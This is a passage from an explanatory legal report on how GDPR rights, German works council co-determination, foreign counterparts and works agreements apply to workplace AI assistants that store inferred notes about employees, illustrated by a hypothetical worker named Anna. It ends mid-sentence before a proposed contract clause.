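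An explanation of this kind, such as "If you had not asked for 12 checks in March, the note would not exist", would show Anna what to dispute. But a language model makes it harder to give. If an employer asked Copilot why it wrote the note, it could give a fluent answer, but that answer would be newly generated text that may not match how the model reached its conclusion. The court requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied. A record of which chats the system used when it wrote the entry would meet that requirement much better.

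The vendor might object that its instructions to the model are trade secrets. Dun & Bradstreet had made a similar argument, and Austrian law generally denied access that would reveal a trade secret. The court rejected such a blanket rule. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Anna's employer could not simply answer that Microsoft keeps the details confidential, because the employer is the controller and its contract must oblige Microsoft, as processor, to help it respond to such requests.

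This right is much narrower than it appears, because the duty to explain the logic clearly applies only to automated decisions under Article 22. If Anna's manager made the decision himself, she gets the data but not the reasoning. She can still check that the data are correct, because the Court of Justice of the EU has confirmed that the general right of access must allow this. The court also held that Article 14 covers personal data a company generates itself, so the employer must tell staff, without being asked, that it holds such data and where they come from. The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation for decisions based on certain high-risk systems.

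### A right to reasonable inferences

Each of these rights is weaker when the data are inferences about a person. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt start from this problem in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), where they call inferences the "economy class" of personal data. Citing *YS* and *Nowak*, they argued that the Court of Justice had kept data protection law from being used to judge whether a decision or assessment was sound. A person could see an assessment but had little power to contest it on its merits.

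They proposed a new right covering high-risk inferences, which damage privacy or reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the company's purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge an inference she considered unreasonable.

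In Anna's case, this would rightly require the employer to show that asking for checks on spreadsheets indicates weak numeracy, instead of requiring her to prove that she can calculate. The employer almost certainly couldn't show that, since careful analysts ask for checks too.

One reply is that existing law can already do most of this. If the accuracy principle applies to opinions, as Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue, Anna can contest the entry on its merits. An employer must also justify its profiling in an impact assessment, and *Dun & Bradstreet* has since strengthened the right to an explanation. On this view, workers need better enforcement more than new rights. But a worker usually doesn't see the impact assessment, and the ruling helps her only when Article 22 applies.

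A more difficult objection is that "reasonable" is vague. Someone has to decide which inferences are acceptable, and regulators have little experience judging statistical methods or ideas about ability. Companies with a lot of data might also pass the reliability test for inferences that employees would find highly intrusive. The proposal partly anticipates this by also asking whether the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, but people can still disagree about what is acceptable.

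Copilot may also draw too many small conclusions about each employee for anyone to justify them one at a time. The proposal's restriction to high-risk inferences helps, but an entry like Anna's may become high-risk only when a manager reads it. A workable version would probably have to apply to types of inference. An employer could, for example, allow notes on projects and formatting but require a justification for any note on ability. A works council could negotiate such rules without waiting for new legislation.

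### What the Digital Omnibus would change

EU lawmakers are moving in the other direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would simplify several digital laws, including the GDPR. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate legislation, has since changed many of the proposals. Its changes appear in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft of its position from June.

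| | Commission's proposal | Council's June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Access requests | Employer may refuse or charge if the person abuses the right for purposes other than data protection | Employer may refuse or charge if it demonstrates an abusive intention |
| Automated decisions | Allowed under conditions | Right not to be subject to them, with exceptions |
| "Necessary" for a contract | Includes decisions that a human could also take | Same |
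| Duty to inform people | Lighter for simple cases, but not in employment | Same |
| Definition of personal data | Narrower | Unchanged, with new rules on pseudonymised data |

The change to access requests would affect Anna most. At present she doesn't have to give a reason for a request. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a patient could have a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible malpractice claim. Under the Commission's wording, an employer could argue that a worker who wants evidence for a labour dispute is abusing the right. Correcting a false note about herself is clearly a data protection purpose, but Anna may also want to prove that she lost a project because of it.

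According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation close to the Social Democrats, access is one of the few GDPR rights that are well enforced at work. Workers have used it to obtain evidence for labour cases, which is especially valuable in countries where courts have no discovery procedure and the claimant bears the burden of proof. The foundation recommends rejecting the Commission's restriction on access requests.

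Turki (2026), in *Datenmissbrauch am Arbeitsplatz könnte bald schwerer aufzudecken sein*, describes a study that Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec did for the European Trade Union Institute. They applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases that had ended in official action or successful lawsuits, including cases brought by ride-hailing drivers. They concluded that workers might have to write more precise requests, fight refusals or pay for legal help to get information their employer already had. The institute is part of the trade union movement, and nobody can know how judges would have decided those cases under different rules, but the study does show which argument an employer would use.

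The EU's data protection authorities took a middle position in February 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of their joint opinion, they welcomed a clearer definition of abuse but wanted to link it to abusive intention. The Council of the EU followed this approach in its June draft, which also says that repeated requests are not automatically excessive. The draft's examples of abuse include demanding money in return for withdrawing a request and using a right with the intention to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". An employer facing a lawsuit could try to apply the second example to a worker who asks for her data during the case.

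The campaign network EDRi (2026) warned that the Commission's proposal would allow automated decisions subject to conditions, instead of prohibiting them with exceptions, and that such decisions could become the default in employment. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the Council's apparent removal of this change. But the June draft kept the looser test of necessity, so an employer could argue that it needs software to allocate bonuses under the employment contract even though a manager could do it. Anna could still demand human review of the result, but she would find it harder to stop the practice.

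The proposals on AI and sensitive data would help employers less than they might hope. The Commission wanted to tolerate sensitive data that end up in AI systems incidentally. The June draft does not extend this to data that a system acquires directly while in use, so it would not legalise a note that Anna may have dyscalculia. The narrower definition of personal data would have made little difference to her entry, because her employer knows who she is, but it might have mattered for the usage data that Microsoft keeps under pseudonyms.

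EU member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It keeps the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The German objections Rudl reports concern the rules on cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not employees' rights.

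The European Parliament must agree its own position before it can negotiate a final text with the Council. Its members tabled over 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, which the campaign group noyb analysed in its *Ranking*. In October Rudl expected a position in February 2027, but in early December *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its negotiations after a split within the conservative EPP, Parliament's largest group. EU leaders had wanted a deal by the end of 2026. Until a deal is reached, Anna can send her access request under the existing rules, without giving a reason.

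## When does a works council have a say over an assistant's memory?

The rights described so far belong to Anna alone, and she can use most of them only once the entry "needs help with quantitative work" exists. A works council can act before the assistant has written anything about anyone. It would rely mainly on section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, which covers devices "designed to monitor" staff. Few employers buy an assistant to monitor staff, so much depends on how the courts read "designed".

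### What the software could do

Germany's Federal Labour Court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, has interpreted works councils' say over monitoring devices broadly since the 1970s. A device counts as designed for monitoring if it is objectively suited to collecting and recording information about an employee's behaviour or performance. The employer's intentions don't matter, because employees feel the pressure either way. Anna cannot check whether her employer keeps a promise never to look at her chats, so she may stop asking the assistant for second checks.

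Employers object that nearly every program meets this test, which is true. In 2018 the court refused to exempt trivial cases, after an employer argued that it could record attendance in an ordinary Excel spreadsheet without asking its council. A council can approve a harmless program quickly, but larger systems face delays. The law firm GÖRG says in *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025) that negotiations over IT systems typically take months.

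The court held in 1984 that a machine's evaluation of performance data is enough to give the works council a say, even if people gathered the data themselves. In that case, a company wanted to process reports that its service technicians had filled in by hand. An assistant that turns a dozen chats into a remark about Anna's numeracy is also evaluating data. An employer might argue that Copilot's memory only condenses existing chats and emails, but the court rejected a similar argument.

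Keeping the data on a vendor's servers does little to free an employer from needing the works council's agreement. In 2004 the court held that a company needed its council's agreement before sending staff to a customer that scanned their fingerprints at the entrance, even though the customer owned the scanner. In 2016 it required agreement for the comment function on a blood donation service's Facebook page, where visitors could post remarks about individual employees.

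A works council can also have a say over information about a team if the team is so small that each member feels the pressure. A smart report from Claude on a team of four would therefore probably need the council's agreement, even with the names hidden.

### The Office 365 decision

The closest precedent for Copilot is the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2022), a decision on Office 365, into which Microsoft later built the assistant. The employer wanted to run Office 365 at all its sites in a single, centrally administered tenant. Its central works council, a body of delegates from the local councils, had agreed in April 2019. The local council at a distribution centre with about 2,000 employees went to court because it wanted to negotiate its own terms.

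The court confirmed the undisputed point that Office 365 falls under the monitoring clause, because employers can use the data its programs produce to check on staff. The judges looked more closely at the software to decide which council was responsible. They found that a central administrator could trace when any user was online and open all user data from the desktop programs, and that the software offered no way to restrict this to particular people. Because the administrator could monitor staff at every site, the rules had to cover every site, and only the central council could agree them.

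The court held that the introduction and use of the software are one matter, which two councils cannot divide. The central council therefore has to settle all of it, including any special conditions at individual sites. The court rejected the local council's argument that even if the launch needed a central decision, daily use did not.

Anna's own works council may therefore have no power to block Copilot's memory, and the terms that bind her may come from delegates she did not elect directly. But the ruling makes it difficult for her employer to claim that only the launch of Copilot needed agreement and that what it stores afterwards is a technical detail.

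### What the council can enforce

A conciliation committee that has to settle the terms could, for example, order the memory switched off or forbid administrators to search it except in specified cases. It must also respect employees' personality rights. The Bundesarbeitsgericht (2017) struck down a committee's decision allowing an insurer to compile detailed workload statistics on its staff, because the employer's interests did not justify the intrusion. So a committee probably could not approve an assistant that continuously rated everyone's skills for their managers, even if it thought this would help the business.

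The council also has to argue in terms of monitoring. Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law* (2025) reports a ruling by the regional labour court for Hesse that councils have no enforceable co-determination right over data protection as such. On this view, a council could insist that managers never read memories, but might not be able to force through rules on which legal basis the employer uses. Many rules both protect data and limit monitoring. If the assistant deletes inferred notes after three months, it holds less personal data and administrators have less to read, so a council should present the deletion period as a limit on monitoring.

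A council may need more than one procedure if an employer introduces a new assistant alongside job cuts. Albrecht (2026), in *Klare Grenzen für die Schlichtung bei KI- und Digitalisierungs-Umbau im Betrieb*, reports a ruling by the regional labour court in Cologne on an AI-driven restructuring. The court held that a conciliation committee dealing with the restructuring cannot also decide on the introduction and use of the AI systems if either side objects.

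If an employer goes ahead without agreement, the council can ask a labour court to stop it, and in urgent cases the court can issue an interim injunction. In principle, employees don't have to follow an instruction given in breach of co-determination, so Anna could refuse an order to use the assistant. But the Bundesarbeitsgericht held in *Mitbestimmung* (2021) that a council can have the unlawful situation ended but cannot have its consequences reversed.

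The court would therefore have the memory switched off, but an appraisal that quoted Anna's entry could remain in her file. She would have to challenge the appraisal herself, using her right to correction. It is less clear what would happen to the existing entries. A council would call them part of the unlawful situation because the employer still holds them, while the employer would call them only a consequence of it. If the dispute ended in an employee's dismissal, the breach of co-determination alone would not prevent a labour court from considering what the employer had found.

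### Information and outside experts

Most works councils have no member who can test what an assistant infers about people. Until 2021, a council that wanted an outside expert had to show that it needed one, but since a reform that year the law has presumed the need where AI is involved. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Fall 4*, a teaching case for law students, treats this presumption as irrebuttable, so an employer cannot argue that its own IT department could explain the system just as well.

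The council still has to agree the details with the employer, normally the choice of expert, the questions and the fee, and an employer that wants to delay can haggle over these. For Copilot's memory, the expert could create test accounts, feed them chats like Anna's and record what the system stores. This would show the council far more than Microsoft's product descriptions, without exposing any real employee's entries.

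The same reform explicitly added AI to the employer's duty to inform the council early. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #17* (2024), it also requires employers who use AI to draw up guidelines for selecting staff to get the council's consent to them, just as they must for guidelines written by people. Such guidelines can cover transfers as well as recruitment, so this rule might apply if an assistant helped write the criteria for choosing the forecasting team and joining the team counted as a transfer.

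### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

The best-known German ruling on AI and co-determination went against the works council. As Fingerle and Schubert (2024) describe the case, a global medical technology manufacturer let its staff use ChatGPT and similar tools at work through private accounts, which they paid for themselves, and published guidelines on its intranet. The council asked the Hamburg Labour Court for an interim injunction against both the tools and the guidelines, which the court refused on 16 January 2024.

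Freshfields writes that the employer directed its staff to use ChatGPT, but Fingerle and Schubert call the use voluntary, as does the law firm Loschelder in its summary, *Keine Mitbestimmung bei Guidelines für den Einsatz von ChatGPT über Privataccounts* (2024). Voluntary use seems more likely because employees had to pay for their own accounts.

On monitoring, the court relied on the fact that the company had not installed ChatGPT on its own systems. Employees opened it in a browser and logged in with private accounts, so the company didn't learn who was using it, when or for what. OpenAI may have recorded all this, but the court held that section 87(1) no. 6 applies only if the pressure of being monitored comes from the employer. A browser also records what its user does, but the employer and the employees' representatives had already agreed rules for browsers.

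The council had also invoked its right to a say over rules of conduct in the workplace. The court held that the guidelines concerned how employees do their work, which is for the employer to decide. It found no co-determination right on health grounds either.

This was a first-instance decision in urgent proceedings, and other courts do not have to follow it. Its reasoning about access is convincing, because a manager who cannot obtain any data cannot use them to put pressure on anyone. Its point about the browser is much weaker, because staff can open Copilot and Claude in a browser too. The cases about the fingerprint scanner and the Facebook page also show that an employer can need the works council's agreement for a system that someone else runs. Freshfields reads the ruling as covering only employers that receive no usage data and could not obtain them by agreement with the provider.

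### Three ways to give Anna an assistant

No German court is known to have ruled on an assistant's memory, so the following conclusions are inferences from these decisions.

Suppose Anna uses ChatGPT with her own login. The entry about her numeracy is in an account her employer cannot open, so under the Hamburg court's reasoning the council has no right of co-determination. Company data may still reach a vendor that has no contract with the employer. The council's position changes if the employer pays for the accounts and receives usage figures. It may also change if the company's security software logs which websites staff visit and what they paste into them, because that software would need the council's agreement.

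The council almost certainly still has a say if the employer provides Copilot with personalisation switched off. Prompts and answers remain in mailboxes that administrators can search, and the audit log records who used Copilot and when. The court described this kind of access in the Office 365 case. An employer could avoid co-determination only with an assistant that kept no records traceable to individuals. Few companies would want one, because they need such records for audits and lawsuits.

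The case for co-determination is strongest when administrators can search the assistant's memory. The software has already written down an opinion of Anna, so nobody has to read hundreds of chats to form one. The objective test makes the memory's purpose irrelevant, so it would not help the employer to say that the memory only serves to improve answers. The employer's better argument is that a guess about Anna's ability is not information about her performance, since many of the decided cases concern records of events, such as when someone was online. But a wrong guess puts at least as much pressure on an employee as an accurate record does, and the 1984 ruling already extended the clause to evaluations.

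A vendor could also build a memory that only the user can open. Under the Hamburg reasoning, the council might then lose its say over the memory but keep its say over the chat logs. Anna may prefer this design to a searchable memory with strict rules, since she would not have to trust anyone to follow them. But if the assistant kept treating her as weak with numbers, the council would have no right to make the employer change it.

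### Features that arrive after the agreement

A works council that approved Microsoft 365 in 2021 did so before the package included an assistant that remembered its users. Microsoft has since added several kinds of memory, most of them on by default. A change that gives software new ways to monitor staff needs new agreement from the council. Such an agreement can be narrow. In a settlement recorded by the Arbeitsgericht Hannover (2026), the works council consented to a single module, "Fahrzeugzustand" (vehicle condition), which the employer could introduce from 1 May 2026.

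Cloud software vendors decide when a feature arrives, and the employer may first hear of it in a notice to administrators. The employer can use the Enhanced Personalization setting to keep Copilot's memory off until it has talked to the council. But if the employer misses the notice, the assistant may write thousands of entries before anyone informs the council.

Whether the old agreement covers memory then depends on its wording. If it lists the approved functions, memory is plainly not covered. If it approves "Microsoft 365 and its updates", the employer will say that the council has already consented. A council cannot give up its co-determination right wholesale in advance, so it could dispute this, but the memory would be running in the meantime.

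German employers are campaigning for less co-determination. Tageblatt's *Arbeitgeber* (2026) reported in September that they want to reform works councils' rights, which they consider too slow and in some respects too extensive. Vendors now release features within months, so the complaint about speed has some basis. But a stricter deadline would give a council less time to test a feature that writes notes about people, and would make it depend even more on getting information early.

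### Workplaces without a council

Most German workplaces have no works council. Employees can elect one in workplaces with at least five permanent staff, but they don't have to. In its annual survey, the Institute for Employment Research (IAB) found in the early 2020s that only about 7 or 8% of eligible private-sector workplaces had one. These were mostly larger workplaces and employed roughly four in ten workers. If Anna works for a small firm, she probably has no council to veto the assistant's memory or call in an expert, and has to rely on her individual rights.

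Staff cannot always choose the unit that elects the council. According to the law firm Göhmann's *Newsletter Arbeitsrecht* (2026), the Federal Labour Court decided in January 2026, in a case involving an ordering platform, that part of a workplace could not have its own council if it was not sufficiently independent. Companies that direct staff through an app may have few managers on site, which makes it harder to show that a local unit is independent.

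Public employees elect staff councils under separate federal and state laws. The 2021 reform did not add AI rules to the federal law on staff councils, and some observers want legislators to add them. Zöllner (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb*, asks whether the omission really leaves these employees with less protection, since staff councils have their own co-determination rights.

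Klengel (2026), in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, argues that works councils are doing their best to reduce the risks of AI, but that standards above company level will be indispensable in the medium term. Klengel directs the Hugo Sinzheimer Institute, the labour law institute of the unions' Hans Böckler Foundation, and so has an interest in broader rules. The coverage figures still support the argument, because an agreement at one company does not cover staff at other companies.

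### May the council read Anna's entry?

A works council might ask to see an assistant's memories itself to check whether managers obey the council's rules. The regional labour court in Cologne recently limited this kind of access in a case about working-time records, which the law firm Heuking describes in *Permanent Data Access for Local Works Councils?* (2026). Two employers ran 20 sites, each with its own works council, and a shared time-recording system. In 2018 they agreed with the central works council that local councils could read the records at any time. The records included reasons for absence, such as illness or maternity leave.

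One local council used this access to make a spreadsheet of all employees' sick days and saved it unencrypted on an internal drive. The data protection officer demanded an immediate end to the access, and the employers blocked it for every council. The central council sued to restore it and lost.

The court gave two reasons. The central council had no power to enforce the access, because each local council decides for itself how to carry out its duty under section 80 to check that the employer obeys the law. Permanent access also violated data protection law, because a council needs information for a particular task, and constant access without a specific occasion goes beyond that. The employer may check the data before handing them over and remove what is irrelevant.

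Earlier case law supports this. The Bundesarbeitsgericht (2011) dismissed a central works council's claim to online access to an insurer's files on its employees. The employer also has a legal reason to be cautious. Section 79a of the Works Constitution Act, which the Hugo Sinzheimer Institut (2026) discusses in a lecture, makes the employer the controller for personal data that the council processes in its work, so the employer could be responsible for a spreadsheet it has never seen.

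These rulings suit Anna better than they might seem to, because she may not want her colleagues on the council to read that she needs help with numbers any more than she wants her manager to. The council can do most of its checking without her entry, by asking which categories of memory the system holds, who searched them and why. If a complaint requires the entry itself, Anna can show it to a council member.

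Under the Cologne and Office 365 rulings, the central council negotiates the rules for the assistant, but each local council has to check for itself whether the employer follows them. Unless the local councils share what they find, they might miss a pattern, for example if 20 councils each see one odd search of a mailbox.

### Austria, the Netherlands and France

Austria, the Netherlands and France give employees' representatives different powers over the same software.

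| | What the employer needs | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Works council's agreement to devices suited to monitoring | Conciliation committee decides |
| Austria | Works agreement where monitoring touches human dignity; consent for certain other systems that process or evaluate staff data | Nobody can override a refusal in dignity cases; an arbitration board can in the others |
| Netherlands | Works council's consent to rules on staff data and monitoring systems | Employer can ask a court for permission |
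| France | Consultation of the staff committee | Employer decides |

Austrian works councils have the strongest veto, but it covers less. Employers need the works council's agreement for monitoring that affects human dignity without violating it, and no agreement can make a violation lawful. In 2006 the Supreme Court applied this rule to a hospital that had introduced a fingerprint time clock against the works council's wishes, although a magnetic card could have recorded working hours.

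An assistant that constantly records conclusions about people's abilities would probably touch their dignity too. An employer would reply that the memory is only a system for processing staff data, a classification that would let an arbitration board replace the council's consent. The template from the Viennese research centre FORBA, *Betriebsvereinbarung über die Einführung und Anwendung von Microsoft 365* (2022), avoids this dispute by citing the sections on both kinds of system. It predates Copilot, so a council would have to add rules on memory. In Austrian workplaces without a council, monitoring that touches human dignity requires each employee's consent, which gives Anna's counterpart there a protection Anna would lack.

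Even a well-informed council may have trouble telling what it is regulating. *Die wunderbare Welt von Microsoft* (2023), a brochure for Austrian works councils by the white-collar union Gewerkschaft GPA, quotes a user who could no longer tell whether he was still in Microsoft 365. Assistants that work across several programs make this confusion worse.

Dutch law spells out the test that German judges had to develop. Article 27 of the Works Councils Act requires the council's consent to rules on systems intended for, or suited to, monitoring employees' attendance, behaviour or performance. It separately requires consent to rules on handling staff data, so a Dutch council doesn't have to present a data protection demand as a limit on monitoring. If the council refuses, a judge can give permission when the refusal is unreasonable or the employer has compelling business reasons. If the employer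 proceeds without consent, the council has one month to declare the decision void. Companies with at least 50 staff must have a council.

In France, companies with at least 50 employees must consult their social and economic committee, the elected staff body, before they introduce new technology or monitor staff. Consultation normally takes one month, or two if the committee calls in an expert. The employer may then switch on an assistant's memory even if the committee unanimously opposes it, but a court can make the employer wait until the consultation is complete. In 2024 a company began a pilot of new AI tools before its committee had given an opinion. The company argued that the pilot was only an experiment, but on 14 February 2025 the court in Nanterre found that at least some employees were already using the tools, so the company had begun to introduce them. The court ordered the company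 to suspend the tools until the consultation was complete.

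## What do works agreements and union contracts say about these profiles?

Microsoft's own German works council raised the problem in Anna's case before Copilot had a memory. According to Microsoft (2024), the council objected that people could read some of Copilot's answers as appraisals of individual employees, and that Copilot might draw conclusions about them without the data to support them. For example, if asked, it might summarise a meeting and rank the participants by performance.

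The council agreed to a "tolerance phase", in which employees could use Copilot under certain restrictions while the council continued its review. Some council members were among the first users and passed their criticism on to the engineers. In France, a committee that included council members tested new tools in weekly sessions, and the council approved further use in February 2024. The Dutch council was the last to accept the rollout.

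This account comes from Microsoft, which presents works councils as a "competitive advantage". The German council's view appears only in remarks by its chairman, Carsten Schleicher, who says the council wanted to deal with the risk that employers would use AI to control performance and behaviour, but was not against AI. Microsoft does not list the restrictions the council set or the changes its engineers made, so another council can copy the procedure but not the terms.

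The assurances given then are also out of date. Edith Dubuisson, who manages Microsoft's relations with the French council, described Copilot as "not proactive in what it does", but it now stores notes on its users without being asked. A council that approved Copilot on the earlier understanding would need a right to reopen the question.

*IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, by the law firm CMS, recommends a similar arrangement to employers. The employer and the works council sign a toleration agreement for a fixed period, an expert group monitors the system or the council gets audit rights, and a full works agreement follows. For an assistant that takes notes, the toleration agreement should also settle what happens to the notes if the talks fail. Otherwise Anna's entry could stay in her mailbox after the trial ends.

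### Signed agreements and templates

Few German companies have rules written specifically for AI. *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (Ranft and Wannöffel, 2026) cites surveys in which the share rose from 2% in 2024 to 13% in 2025. Many more had a general IT agreement that also applied to AI, 37% in 2025, up from 25% in 2024. Such an agreement can cover an assistant even if nobody who signed it considered what the assistant would remember.

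It is hard to find out what companies have agreed on Copilot. In *Praxisbeispiele KI*, the unions' foundation, Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, asks works councils to send in their agreements, including any on Copilot, and promises to evaluate them confidentially and anonymously. Councils are more likely to share their texts on these terms, but outsiders cannot check how a particular employer applies a clause.

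Thalia Theater in Hamburg and its works council signed a publicly available works agreement, *Betriebsvereinbarung zur Pilotierung von Microsoft M365*, in 2025 for a trial with about 70 staff. It declares any use of personal data to control performance or behaviour "unzulässig und ausgeschlossen" (impermissible and excluded), apart from exceptions in an annex and in an older IT agreement. Staff may use only listed applications, which do not include Copilot.

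The two sides also blocked two programs by name, Viva Insights and MyAnalytics, because both analyse how people work. Although MyAnalytics gives employees information about their own habits, the agreement records considerable data protection concerns about it. An employer that defended an assistant's memory as a private aid to the user would face the same objection under this agreement.

The agreement is weaker on changes to programs already on the list. A new application needs the council's agreement, but for a feature update the employer only has to inform the council and discuss the update if necessary or if either side asks. The council keeps its statutory rights, so it could still insist on co-determination over a memory feature that Microsoft added to Outlook, but it would first have to recognise from the update notice that the feature stores notes about people.

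The January 2026 edition of the FORBA template for Austrian works councils contains the strictest rule on profiles. Its "Profilingverbot" (ban on profiling) prohibits all automated evaluation of an employee's personal characteristics, including performance, preferences, reliability and behaviour, unless the parties expressly agree otherwise. The list closely follows the GDPR's definition of profiling, but the GDPR permits profiling under certain conditions.

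Under this rule, Copilot could not lawfully record that Anna "needs help with quantitative work". It also could not infer that she likes short emails, because that is a preference. An employer that signed the template and left personalisation on would probably be in breach within days. But the template's separate section on AI, which mentions Copilot, only requires the employer to inform, involve and consult the council. An employer could read that section, assume personalisation was allowed, and miss the ban one page earlier.

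FORBA also gives employees the right to a plain-language list of their data, and to have wrong entries corrected or, "where technically possible", deleted. That condition shouldn't matter for Copilot's stored memories, which administrators can delete, but it would if the employer had trained a model on Anna's corrections. The works council may inspect all logs and analyses, but Microsoft's audit log does not record changes to memory, so it would not show the council when the entry appeared.

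Ranft and Wannöffel wrote their template at a joint office of Ruhr University Bochum and IG Metall. The template bars employers from using data from AI systems for appraisals or warnings and requires a written record of each access to personal data. Any decision about an employee that an employer bases on information it obtained in breach of the agreement is "unwirksam und rückgängig zu machen" (void and to be reversed).

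This last rule would fill a gap, because the courts let a works council stop an unlawful use of software but not reverse its consequences. Under the template, the employer would have promised to reverse those consequences, so Anna could demand that it withdraw an appraisal based on her entry.

The template's ban on using such data as evidence is less reliable. In a 2023 case about camera recordings at a factory gate, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that employers and works councils cannot ban evidence that procedural law allows. So a court might still consider the entry in a dismissal case. The template would help Anna more with appraisals and project staffing, which seldom reach a court.

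| | Thalia Theater (signed, 2025) | FORBA (template, 2026) | Ranft and Wannöffel (template, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the council | Of feature updates | Before new apps or services, and before AI that affects the design of work | Before any change of process |
| Ban on use for appraisal or discipline | Yes, with exceptions | Ban on profiling; no evidence from data gathered in breach | Yes; decisions in breach are void |
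| Inspection by the employee | No clause of its own | List of her data in plain language | GDPR rights |
| Correction | No clause of its own | Yes | GDPR rights; staff can report implausible results |
| Deletion | When the purpose ends, at the latest after the legal period | If wrong, unlawfully obtained or no longer needed, where technically possible | When the purpose ends, or if gathered in breach |
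| Audit by representatives | Council may view system settings | Council may inspect all logs and analyses and call in experts | No checks without the council; written record of each access |
| Later updates | Information, and discussion on request; new apps need agreement | Agreement expires after 12 months if changes allow more processing | Vendor must document every update |

Some agreements leave individual rights entirely to the general law. The agreement on digital communication tools for Bavaria's schools, in the Bayerisches Ministerialblatt (2021), refers staff to their GDPR rights, which they can claim from their own office. Anna has those rights even without an agreement. A works agreement would help her more if it settled questions the GDPR leaves open, such as whether a note on her ability can be "inaccurate" and who has to prove it.

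### Keeping up with the vendor

Copilot has gained several kinds of memory since its launch, so an agreement's rules on updates may matter more than its list of approved functions. Grasy, in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a handbook for IG Metall's works councils, proposes that employers obtain the council's consent before putting a new system into live use, with no deadline for the council's decision. He exempts changes that don't alter the type or extent of staff data processing. This is a sensible distinction for an assistant because a redesigned menu could go ahead, while a feature that starts drawing conclusions from emails would have to wait for consent.

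Grasy also discusses limiting co-determination to a list of sensitive uses, such as evaluating employees' performance, but warns that the agreement would then not cover many AI systems. A general assistant could easily be left out, because employers buy it to draft letters and its notes on people's abilities are a by-product.

Public employers sometimes let a disputed system run during negotiations. Under Universität Oldenburg's *Erläuterungen zur IT-Rahmen-DV*, a change that the staff council rejects may continue for up to 12 months, and the university can ask the council for one extension of the same length. If they still disagree, the change has to stop. An assistant could take notes on employees for a year against their representatives' will, so an agreement with such a rule should at least exclude functions that evaluate people.

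Ranft and Wannöffel regard Deutsche Telekom as one of the most relevant German examples of a different approach. In 2022 its group works council and management signed an "AI manifesto" based on the view that AI keeps changing after it is introduced. A joint board with equal numbers from both sides meets every four weeks to rate planned AI systems by their risk to employees, and it can reconsider the rating of a system already in use. At the lowest risk level the existing IT agreement continues to apply, while from the second level up the parties normally renegotiate parts of it.

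A board like this could raise Copilot's rating in the same month Microsoft announced a new memory feature. But it needs people with the time to read vendors' notices and the knowledge to assess them. Ranft and Wannöffel point out that councils in small and medium-sized firms often have few or no members released from their normal jobs for council work.

### Union contracts

A works agreement binds one employer, whereas a union contract can cover a whole industry. But a study for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung concluded that collective bargaining over AI was emerging and not yet widespread. The study surveyed 148 representatives of service-sector unions in 32 European countries and analysed 31 collective agreements with clauses on AI.

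Unions have concentrated on software that openly directs and measures people. *Algorithmic Management Guidelines for Collective Bargaining* (2024), from UNI Global Union, an international federation of service-sector unions, criticises constant surveillance, real-time performance feedback and unsustainable productivity targets, which are pressing problems in warehouses and call centres. But Anna has no target or score, and may not know that the assistant has assessed her.

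The federation also keeps a database of clauses. According to Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining*, these clauses often include a right to contest decisions made by AI systems. This right may not be enough for Anna, because the entry about her numeracy isn't a decision. If her manager reads it and leaves her out of the forecasting project, he has made the decision, not the AI system. She needs a right to contest the entry before anyone acts on it.

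The largest North American source is an inventory at the UC Berkeley Labor Center. According to DAIR's *Contract Language*, Lisa Kresge reviewed more than 500 contracts for it and published provisions on workplace technology from over 175 of them. Many of the contract tools are older than generative AI. *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology* (Kresge, 2020) already described joint union-management committees, which could take up an assistant's memory even if the contract never mentions it.

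A union can also enforce contract language against an employer that ignores it. *It's Your Contract*, from the Communications Workers of America (CWA), reports that journalists at the news company POLITICO won an arbitration case after management introduced AI tools without following the negotiated safeguards. At the telephone company Frontier in California, a new three-year contract sets up a procedure for introducing AI tools. The POLITICO dispute was about journalistic standards, not profiles of staff, but an employer could easily switch on an assistant's memory in the same way, without taking the steps it had promised.

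Contract language on AI has to be precise. Jerome Morrison, an officer of a CWA local union, warns in NABET-CWA's *CWA Tackles Big AI Questions in Recent Webinar* that "AI is too much of a catch-all term" and that a contract should distinguish machine learning, automated management software and surveillance technology. An assistant's memory doesn't clearly belong to any of these categories. An employer could argue that it falls outside a surveillance clause because nobody is watching, and outside an automated management clause because it doesn't manage anyone.

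Some evidence suggests that such clauses make a difference. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) surveyed 985 union members who remembered their last contract negotiation. Those whose contracts had provisions on automated management and surveillance were more likely to say they understood the tools and had meaningful input into their use. The provisions may not be the cause, since strong unions probably both win better clauses and keep their members better informed.

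### A clause on memory

None of the clauses described here names an assistant's memory or an inferred profile. FORBA's ban on profiling comes closest, because it covers the conclusions as well as their use by a manager. Unpublished company agreements may go further. A clause for Anna's workplace could read as follows:

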